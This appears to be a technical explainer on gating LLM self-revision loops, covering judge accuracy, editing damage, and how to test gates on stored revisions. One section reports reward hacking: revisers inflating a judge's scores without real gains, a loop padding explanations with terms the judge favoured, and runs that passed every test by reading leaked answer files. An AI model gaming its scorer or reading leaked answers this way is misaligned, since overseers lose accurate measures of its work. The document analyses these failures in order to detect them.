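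Larger models didn't do clearly better. Within the Qwen2.5 family, AUROC was mostly between 0.73 and 0.83 for models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. These are all open models well behind today's strongest, so it is unknown how well a current frontier model could do.

Adding more models that revised in response to one another didn't help either. On TruthfulQA questions where most of a group started out wrong, the group's final consensus was right at most 32% of the time, compared with at least 71% where most started out right. Using a simple mathematical model, Hu estimates that a gate would need an AUROC of about 0.96 to prevent this. Judges who vote without conferring may do better than these groups.

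### From peer pressure to self-revision

The same logic applies to self-revision. When a model drops a right answer, for whatever reason, blocking the change requires recognising that the answer was right.

The measured limits may not apply when a model revises its own answer. The model often works through the problem again, and the new working may contain an error that a scorer can find, whereas a list of peers' votes contains no working to check. The peers in Hu's experiment also disagreed with right and wrong answers alike. Without that pressure, models can be more selective, as they were on the mathematics questions in the experiment by Tao and colleagues. When a model changes wrong answers far more often than right ones, a change is some evidence that the first answer was wrong.

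Even so, when no peers are involved, a model's confidence is an imperfect guide to whether its answer is correct. On GSM8K and the harder MATH problems, where the model writes out its answer, Hu's best signals had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.85. A gate that relies only on the reviser's confidence would probably have a similar limit in self-revision, though Hu didn't test this directly.

A gate can overcome the limit if its scorer has information the reviser lacked. The scorer might get it by running a calculation, looking up a source, or solving the problem again from scratch. The chemistry system's database and DRAGO's solver both provide such information when their references and checks are sound. Auditing the same text again with the same model mostly doesn't provide it.

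In Hu's experiments, a unanimous wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a mixed one. A loop that collects several critiques should therefore generate them separately and show the reviser any disagreement, since a false consensus is likely to do damage that the gate can't detect.

### A reviser that learns to please the scorer

A reasonably accurate scorer can become less accurate as the loop runs, because each round of feedback gives the reviser more information about what the scorer rewards. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure stays level or falls.

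Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested this on 23 college application essays written by people. In each run, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 played both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote it. Three human raters with a background in the humanities then scored every version using the same rubric. No rater saw two versions of the same essay from one run.

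With GPT-3.5, the judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the rewritten essays much higher than the humans did. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. The exception was grammar and punctuation, where both sets of scores rose throughout. GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but less so, and the human scores rose in the later rounds.

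A second copy of the GPT-3.5 judge scored each essay without seeing the earlier conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The scores from the judge in the loop clearly differed from the human scores when author and judge had seen the same number of earlier rounds. When they had seen different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant, though 23 essays per setting are too few to rule out a smaller gap. Pan and colleagues suspect that author and judge misread the rubric in the same way because they are the same model, but they didn't test this with two different models. The result supports auditing both versions in a fresh context.

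GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old models, and the more recent evidence mostly concerns stronger optimization pressure than a few rounds of feedback. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, using its own verdicts on its GSM8K solutions as the reward. The share of solutions that the judge passed rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were right went from 20.9% to 20.2%. When the same procedure rewarded right answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's pass rate didn't inflate.

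These numbers probably overstate the danger for a gate, because training changes the model itself and a revision loop doesn't. Before training, Qwen3-4B passed 65% of its own wrong solutions, while Llama-3.1-8B passed only 13% of its own and showed a weaker version of the effect. A builder can measure this rate before running a loop, since a judge that passes most wrong answers can also let through many revisions that only sound better.

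Wahi reports a case that involved no training. A judge checked whether a contract reviewer's reasoning matched a human's, and it weighted certain standard terms heavily. The self-correction loop rewrote the reviewer's instructions so that every explanation opened with a paragraph full of those terms. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewer was no better at finding defects.

Held-out test cases might not have caught this, because the same judge would have rewarded the same terms there too. Catching it requires a measure that doesn't depend on the judge, such as the share of reported defects that are real, or a person's review of a sample of accepted revisions. It also seems sensible to keep the critic separate from the acceptance scorer and to hide the scorer's criteria from the reviser, though none of these studies tested that arrangement.

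Rewriting the judge's instructions is a less promising remedy. Wahi tried four rewrites to make a judge of code quality less lenient, and none raised its exact agreement with the reference scores above the original 46.3%. Asking the judge for its reasons before the score, with the same marking scheme, raised agreement to 51.9%. That is 28 matches instead of 25 on 54 code directories, which could easily be chance.

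Wahi does have a simple test for one form of cheating. One contract case mistakenly required the model to flag a full stop as a serious violation, which no honest review would do. Some runs scored 47 out of 47, including that case, because the model had found saved copies of the answers. Without access to those files, it scored 68.1%. A builder can deliberately plant an impossible item and investigate any revision that passes it. This catches leaked answers, but not flattering language. Wahi's account also comes from one person's systems and fairly small test sets, so it is better evidence that these failures happen than of how often they happen.

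### Damage outside what is scored

A scorer can be right about everything it checks and still miss the harm. Suppose a summary of a rental contract gives the wrong deadline, and a critique identifies the error. The reviser corrects the deadline but also changes the correct deposit of €1,800 to €1,300. A scorer that checks only the deadline fails the draft and passes the revision, so the gate accepts the wrong deposit.

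Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much damage editing does to whole documents. They took real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and music notation, and wrote pairs of instructions, the second of which undoes the first. For example, the first might split a ledger into a file for each type of expense, and the second would merge the files back in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original ledger after following both.

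Each model made ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, each in a new session. A program written for each type of document then extracted the document's contents and scored how closely they matched the original. For a recipe, it treated 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter as the same, but lowered the score sharply if 200 g had become 800 g.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
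|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

These three models, the strongest of the 19 tested, lost an average of 25% by the end, while the average loss across all 19 was 50%. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the models kept intact.

The damage was concentrated in a few bad edits. Many round trips were nearly perfect, while drops of at least 10 points in a single round trip accounted for about 80% of the total loss. This should help gates somewhat, since a large loss is easier to detect than many small ones. But the strongest models mostly corrupted content instead of deleting it, so checking that a revision hasn't become much shorter would miss most of their damage.

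The 25% figure is a drop in a weighted score, not a quarter of the words, and one wrong quantity can lower the score more than its length suggests. The method only works with edits that can be undone, which rules out most rewriting for style. Many of the edits reorganised a whole document, which did more damage than local changes to the text, so twenty ordinary corrections would probably do less harm.

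The method may also make the models' scores somewhat too high, because a half-finished first edit is easier to undo. Laban and colleagues used a model to check a sample of edits, and it classified 16.7% of them as only partly done. A round trip can't show which of its two edits caused a loss. Newer models may do better. The version of GPT-4o in the test, which was 16 months older than GPT-5.4, scored only 14.7 after 20 edits.

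*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* also tested a loop with a gate-like rule. A small model transcribed 476 financial tables and 272 tables from other documents, then revised each transcription seven times. A separate program scored the transcriptions from 0 to 1 by their similarity to the correct table. The final version was worse than the first for 41.6% of the financial tables and better for 23.9%. For 11.8% of the financial tables, the score dropped by more than 0.10, and the LLM judge failed to detect these severe losses.

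The paper then replayed the recorded versions through a gate that replaced the kept version only if a later one beat its judge score by a set margin. No margin improved on the first transcription in both sets of tables. For the financial tables, the only margins that avoided a loss accepted no revisions. But always picking the best version would have gained 0.019 on the financial tables and 0.026 on the others. Some of the measured damage may come from the reference, since financial tables follow layout conventions that a faithful transcription can break.

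Following the judge's feedback didn't cause this damage. On 99 financial tables, the average loss was the same when the model got only a general request to improve. Telling it to preserve the table's structure reduced severe losses, significantly so for the financial tables, but didn't improve results overall. The protection was also unreliable when the judge's feedback stayed in the prompt. The paper concludes that such loops need a fixed check for structural changes.

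### Comparing the parts that should not have changed

Such a check can work alongside the gate's usual scoring:

1. Before the revision, list the parts of the draft that the critique gives the reviser a reason to change. In the contract example, that is only the deadline.
2. Extract the facts from both versions, such as amounts, dates, names and obligations.
3. Match them up, ignoring differences in wording or units.
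4. If a fact outside the list has changed or disappeared, reject the revision or restore the original fact.

In the example, the deposit is outside the list and has changed, so the gate rejects the revision or puts back the €1,800.

The comparison only checks whether two facts are the same, not which version is right. A program can often do this without knowledge of the subject, so the limit that Hu describes doesn't apply. The comparison can't find errors that were already in the draft, but it can prevent the revision from adding new ones where there was no reason to change anything.

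A model's overall rating of a document is a poor substitute for extracting the facts. Laban and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's ratings of how well a document's content had been preserved with the scores from their own programs. For documents that had kept roughly their original length, the correlation was only 0.47, and the model tended to overrate damaged copies. Simple measures of text overlap instead penalised harmless changes in wording.

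Some good revisions need changes in several places. If the reviser corrects the monthly rent, the yearly total has to change too, and a strict comparison would reject the correction. The list in the first step should therefore include anything that depends on the part being corrected. Revisions that reorganise the whole text are harder to check because it is difficult to match up the facts, and these edits also did the most damage.

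For local corrections, it is safer to have the model return only the replacement passage and let a program insert it, so nothing else can change. Giving a model editing tools isn't enough. GPT-5.4 scored 68.3 after 20 edits with tools to read and write files and run code, compared with 71.5 without them, partly because the models still tended to write files out themselves.

### When an imperfect gate is still worth having

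A reasonable reply to all this is that a gate doesn't have to be perfect. It only has to do better than having no gate, and Hu accepts that even a weak signal can raise accuracy if harmful revisions are common enough. With α and β again standing for the shares of fixes and breakages that the gate accepts, it does better than accepting every revision if it blocks more breakages than fixes, and better than never revising if it accepts more fixes than breakages. Both hold when

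β / α < fixes / breakages < (1 − β) / (1 − α)

The gate in the earlier illustration with an AUROC of 0.72 accepts 21% of the fixes and 5% of the breakages. It beats both accepting every revision and keeping every original answer when there are between 0.24 and 1.2 fixes for every breakage. Zhang's run of Phi-4-reasoning-plus on GSM8K, with 27 fixes and 31 breakages, falls within that range. The gate would turn its net loss of four answers into a gain of about four.

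Llama-3.1-8B had 381 fixes and 44 breakages on the same problems, or 8.7 fixes per breakage. The gate would cut its net gain from 337 correct answers to about 76. Loosening the threshold to accept 95% of the fixes and 79% of the breakages would make the gate useful between 0.84 and 4.1 fixes per breakage, still well below 8.7, so this model does better without the gate. If a breakage does more harm than a fix does good, the builder can count each breakage as several, which favours the gate.

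The condition also assumes that the gate accepts a larger share of fixes than of breakages. If it doesn't, it can't beat both accepting every revision and never revising, whatever the mix of revisions. A gate that scores band gaps against the wrong kind of reference is an extreme case, because it accepts changes from the experimental value to the calculated one and rejects changes back. Which of the two alternatives is better then depends on whether fixes outnumber breakages.

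## Testing a gate before relying on it

Before any user depends on a gate, a builder can count how many fixes and breakages it blocks. The builder starts from the labelled run used to measure revision without a gate.

### Replaying gates on stored revisions

That run already supplies a draft and a raw revision for each case, both marked right or wrong. It should include the drafts that the trigger would skip. Two more steps turn it into a test of gates:

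1. Score both versions with each scorer under consideration, and store the texts, marks and scores.
2. Apply each candidate gate to the stored pairs and count what it blocks.

When there is only one revision, the gate chooses between two finished texts, so a builder can try a hundred margins on the same stored pairs without generating more text. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) call this frozen-trajectory evaluation in *The Calibration Floor*. They used it for a gate that keeps the draft when the model's confidence in it is high enough, but the method works equally well for a gate that compares two scores.

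Two trivial gates can check the replay program itself. A gate that accepts every revision should reproduce the accuracy of the revisions, and a gate that rejects every revision should reproduce the accuracy of the drafts. These checks are worth the few minutes they take. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, a bug made a theoretical curve seem to fit the data almost perfectly until a co-author reviewed the code.

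Trying many gates on the same cases brings back the winner's curse. Chen and colleagues guarded against it by encrypting the labels for half the cases, choosing the threshold on the other half, and testing it once on the sealed half. Their most promising setting was a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters on the TriviaQA question set. On the sealed half, the gate scored 0.5 percentage points higher than always revising or never revising, whichever did better. The gate was not significantly better than revising the same share of drafts at random.

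Replay works less well in longer loops, because rejecting a revision changes what the model writes next. If a stored loop accepted every revision, its second pass started from the first revision. A gate that rejected that revision would have started the second pass from the original draft, and the stored data doesn't include what the model would have written from there. Covering both acceptance and rejection at every pass takes three revisions per case for two passes, seven for three, and 31 for five. Beyond two or three passes, it makes more sense to choose a few gates by replay and then run the whole loop with each.

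The same problem arises if the scorer also writes the criticism that the reviser works from. A new scorer would then lead to different revisions, so replaying the old ones tests it only as a judge. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* ran such a test by rescoring 360 stored revisions with an updated scorer. Of the 94 revisions the new scorer favoured, a separate model judge preferred 73 to the draft, preferred the draft in 7 cases, and called 14 ties. A builder would also need judgments on the other 266 to find out how many good revisions the gate would block.

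### Counting the fixes and breakages a gate blocks

Suppose revision corrects 60 wrong answers and breaks 40 right ones in 1,000 drafts, so accepting every revision gains 20 right answers. The table compares two gates that each block 30 of the 40 harmful revisions.

| Policy | Fixes blocked | Breakages blocked | Fixes kept | Breakages let through | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never revise | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
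| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| Gate A | 15 | 30 | 45 | 10 | +35 |
| Gate B | 45 | 30 | 15 | 10 | +5 |

The difference follows from the earlier rule that, when a breakage does as much harm as a fix does good, a gate must block more breakages than fixes to beat accepting every revision. Gate A blocks 15 more breakages than fixes, so it gains 15 more correct answers than ungated revision, while Gate B gains 15 fewer because it blocks 15 more fixes than breakages.

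Both gates block 75% of breakages, but Gate B also blocks 75% of fixes, a difference that a builder who counted only breakages would miss. Rejecting three-quarters of all revisions at random would produce the same results as Gate B on average, so any test should include a random gate with the same rejection rate as the gate being tested.

Even with 1,000 cases, the evidence that Gate A improves on ungated revision is only moderately strong. The two lead to different outcomes in 45 cases, and the gate does better in 30 of them. By McNemar's test, a lead that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

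### When a breakage costs more than a fix is worth

A breakage may be more serious than a missed fix, for example if people have learned to trust the drafts. If one breakage costs as much as c fixes are worth, the gate beats accepting everything when

c × breakages blocked > fixes blocked

and it beats never revising when

fixes kept > c × breakages let through

The table gives the net value of each policy, counted in fixes.

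| Policy | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never revise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept everything | +20 | −60 | −140 |
| Gate A | +35 | +15 | −5 |
| Gate B | +5 | −15 | −35 |

Gate A is the best of the four policies when c is between 0.5 and 4.5. Above 4.5, its ten remaining breakages outweigh its fixes, and the builder should stop revising or find a stricter gate. Gate B is never the best choice, because it beats accepting everything only when c is above 1.5, and at those values never revising is better still.

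### An audit of real revisions

Writing usually has no right answer, so a test has to compare quality scores. The system in *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution* revised its responses to WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, and accepted a revision only if it outscored the draft by a set margin. Afterwards, Critic-7B, a model that had played no part in the loop, scored both versions from 1 to 10. In the table, "critic preference" is the share of revisions that Critic-7B scored above the draft, with ties counting as half.

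| Model | Decision | Revisions | Score rose | Score fell | No change | Critic preference | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | accepted | 158 | 99 | 33 | 26 | 70.9% | +0.228 |
| Qwen3-8B | rejected | 309 | 132 | 123 | 54 | 51.5% | −0.171 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | accepted | 95 | 54 | 17 | 24 | 69.5% | +0.187 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | rejected | 375 | 143 | 129 | 103 | 51.9% | −0.036 |

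The gate did better than chance: the critic scored about 70% of the accepted revisions higher than the originals, compared with only about 52% of the rejected ones. It still accepted 33 and 17 revisions that lowered the critic's score, and rejected 132 and 143 that would have raised it.

If blocking an improvement counts as much as blocking a decline, this gate did slightly worse than no gate, because it blocked more improvements than declines with both models. But the declines it blocked were larger than the improvements. With Qwen3-8B, accepting every revision would have lowered the average score by about 0.03 points per task, while the gate raised it by 0.07. With Qwen3.8-27B, accepting every revision would have raised the average by about 0.01 points, while the gate raised it by 0.04. When quality varies by degree, adding up the changes in score is therefore a better test of a gate than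 counting rises and falls.

All these gains are small on a ten-point scale, and the critic is a model, so some of the small rises and falls are probably noise. Someone should also read a sample of accepted revisions. In one mathematics answer from another part of the study, the scorer wrongly flagged a correct step. The reviser then deleted everything but the final answer, and the gate accepted the revision.

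### Fixes that only repair the format

A draft may stop before it states an answer that the marking program can find, as with the token cap in Zhang's runs. If the revision then states the answer, the test counts it as a fix, even though the model's answer may not have changed.

Chen and colleagues separate the two kinds of fix by checking whether the program could read each answer.

| Draft's answer | Revision's answer | Effect on the accuracy count |
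|---|---|---|
| readable | readable | change in content |
| unreadable | readable | gain from format if the revision is right |
| readable | unreadable | loss from format if the draft was right |
| unreadable | unreadable | none |

The three effects add up exactly to the total change in accuracy. For the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, revision appeared to raise accuracy by 14.5 points. Changes in content accounted for only 0.7 points, and the other 13.8 came from answers that had become readable.

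Format repairs can also hide damage from content changes. The 2-billion-parameter version appeared to gain 8.0 points on MMLU, but its content changes lowered its score by 2.3 points. Across the two smallest models, content changes did net harm in five of six tests. In models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, they made almost no difference on most question sets, though they raised the 4-billion-parameter model's TriviaQA score by 3.0 points.

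An answer that becomes readable may also have changed, so sorting the cases doesn't prove that format explains everything. Chen and colleagues therefore took the finished drafts and revisions and made the model add a final answer to each, restricted to an option letter or a number. Every answer was then readable. Where at least 8% of the drafts had been unreadable, this closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the change in content. (The paper's text says that this covers eight combinations of model and task, but only six in its table meet the condition.)

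The 9-billion-parameter model still gained 5.3 points on MMLU in this test. Some unreadable drafts may have contained real errors that revision fixed, or the request for a final answer may have given the model another round of reasoning. The gain from better answers is probably between 0.7 and 5.3 points.

A format repair counts as a real fix if another program needs the answer in a set form, but it may make no difference to a person who reads the whole text. In either case, a follow-up prompt can repair the format with less compute than revision. With an early set of prompts, the 4-billion-parameter model left some GSM8K answers unreadable. Prompting it to finish the sentence "Therefore, my final answer is" recovered a right answer in 63.5% of those cases, while two rounds of revision recovered only 19.2%. A builder should fix the format before testing the gate.

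### Lower harm from a system that corrects less

A low breakage count can mislead even when the system is still revising. In *When Lower Harm Misleads*, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) found this kind of problem in image classifiers. They studied corrections by human experts, not models revising their own text, but the measurement problem is the same.

The classifiers first predict visible features of an image, such as the shape of a lump in a breast ultrasound scan, and then use those features to make a diagnosis. An expert can correct a feature, which may make the diagnosis better or worse. Lai and colleagues compared two ways of training the classifiers to use these corrections, one based on average results and the other on the worst case. Both started from the same uncorrected predictions, so any difference came from how the classifiers responded to corrections.

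In all 21 comparisons, worst-case training reduced the harm from corrections but reduced the benefit by more. On one of the three image collections, harm fell by 0.039 and benefit by 0.073, measured by a standard penalty for giving the right diagnosis too low a probability. With the classifier that had less harm, corrections fixed 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points fewer diagnoses. The 21 comparisons are not independent because they share images and models. A separate test on 146 cases showed the same pattern but was too small to be conclusive.

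An experiment on bird photographs shows how a system can reduce harm just by responding less. Lai and colleagues held the starting predictions fixed and penalised the classifier for harmful responses to corrections. The penalty left only 8.5% of the original harm, but only 9.3% of the benefit. When they instead scaled down the ordinary classifier's responses to the same level of harm, the average results were practically the same. The penalty acted much like Gate B, which blocks fixes and breakages in equal proportion.

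Harm can also fall because the initial predictions get worse. In another bird experiment, the penalty reduced harm for all 80 sets of features, but the predictions were also worse for all 80, and almost all of that decline was present before anyone made a correction.

A revision loop can break fewer correct drafts even as its final accuracy falls. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 drafts in the earlier example were right. The 40 breakages are then a harm rate of 5%, and the 60 fixes are a recovery rate of 30%. If the builder switches to a cheaper model that gets only 500 drafts right, and both rates stay the same, breakages fall to 25 but final accuracy drops from 82% to 62.5%. A test report therefore needs the accuracy of the drafts and of the final answers, along with the fixes and breakages.

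### What a test with no breakages can show

Suppose the true breakage rate is p and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no breakages in n cases is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a test finds no breakages in n cases, the true breakage rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This bound, known as the rule of three, follows because a gate with a true rate of about 3/n would have a 5% chance of showing no breakages in n cases.

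Xia applies the rule to the main GSM8K run of GuardedRepair, which had no breakages in 1,319 cases, so the limit is 3/1,319, or about 0.23%. That limit depends heavily on which cases the builder counts.

| Cases counted | Number | Breakage rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | 1,319 | 0.23% |
| Problems with a right draft | 1,261 | 0.24% |
| Right drafts sent for repair | 465 | 0.6% |
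| Accepted revisions | 20 | 14% |

The 0.23% limit applies only while the trigger selects about the same share of drafts. If new kinds of problems made the system accept ten times as many revisions, the figure for accepted revisions would matter more, and 20 cases are too few to estimate it well.

The limit rises to about 4.7/n with one breakage and about 6.3/n with two. One of Xia's reruns had two breakages, which gives a limit of 0.48% of all problems. To show that the harm rate is below 0.1%, a builder would need about 3,000 correct drafts with no breakages. The rule also assumes that the labels are correct, that the test cases resemble real traffic, and that the builder didn't pick the cleanest of several runs.

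### What to log and when to test again

For each case, a builder should log:

- the input, the draft and the complete revision, including revisions that the gate rejects
- every score for both versions, and whether a program could read each answer
- why the trigger fired, and why the gate accepted or rejected the revision
- the versions of the models, prompts, scorer and acceptance rule, along with the token limits and other settings

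Without the rejected revisions, nobody can count the fixes the gate blocked. Keeping complete texts also matters because a model may become unavailable. Partway through Chen and colleagues' study, the service they used withdrew its free version of Hy3, a large model from Tencent, and they couldn't finish collecting its answers.

The stored data determine how much work a later change requires.

| What changed | What to produce again | What the builder can reuse |
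|---|---|---|
| Model or prompt that writes drafts | Drafts, revisions and scores | Questions and right answers |
| Model, prompt or token limit for revisions | Revisions and their scores | Drafts and their scores |
| Scorer that only judges | Scores for both versions | Drafts and revisions |
| Scorer that also criticises drafts | Revisions and all scores | Drafts |
| Margin or other part of the acceptance rule | Nothing, for a single revision pass | All stored data |
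| Kinds of questions that users ask | Everything, on new labelled cases | Nothing |

A small change of prompt can reverse the result. Chen and colleagues first used prompts that showed the answer format with a placeholder, which models sometimes copied literally, and their request for a review often led to reasoning that ran past the token limit. After they gave a real example of the format, asked for shorter reviews and allowed more tokens, the apparent effect of revision for the 2-billion-parameter model on MMLU went from a loss of 5.3 points to a gain of 8.0.

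A prompt that works with one model may also fail with another. Chen and colleagues tried a published prompt that tells a model to keep its answer if it is confident. Its inventors had reported that it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 74.9% to 77.1%, but with the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 89.5% to 85.5%. This was partly because the prompt asked for the answer between pairs of hash signs, which Qwen also uses for headings.

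After a change of scorer, the stored pairs may contain too few breakages for a useful comparison. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution* addresses this by copying sound responses and introducing one defect into each copy, such as a missing requirement, an unsupported claim or irrelevant material. It then measures how often each scorer prefers the sound version, and judges the scorer by the type of defect it handles worst. In two updates on a story-writing task, the old scorers preferred the sound version only 38% and 46% of the time on their worst type, while the new ones did so every time. The new scorers also chose better on separate pairs of ordinary responses, by 10.2 and 4.7 points.

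The gate also needs testing on real revisions, because a scorer that detects a planted fault, such as a missing paragraph, may still overlook the subtler damage that a reviser does. Once the gate is in use, the builder should keep labelling a random sample of live cases, including some that the trigger skipped and some that the gate rejected.
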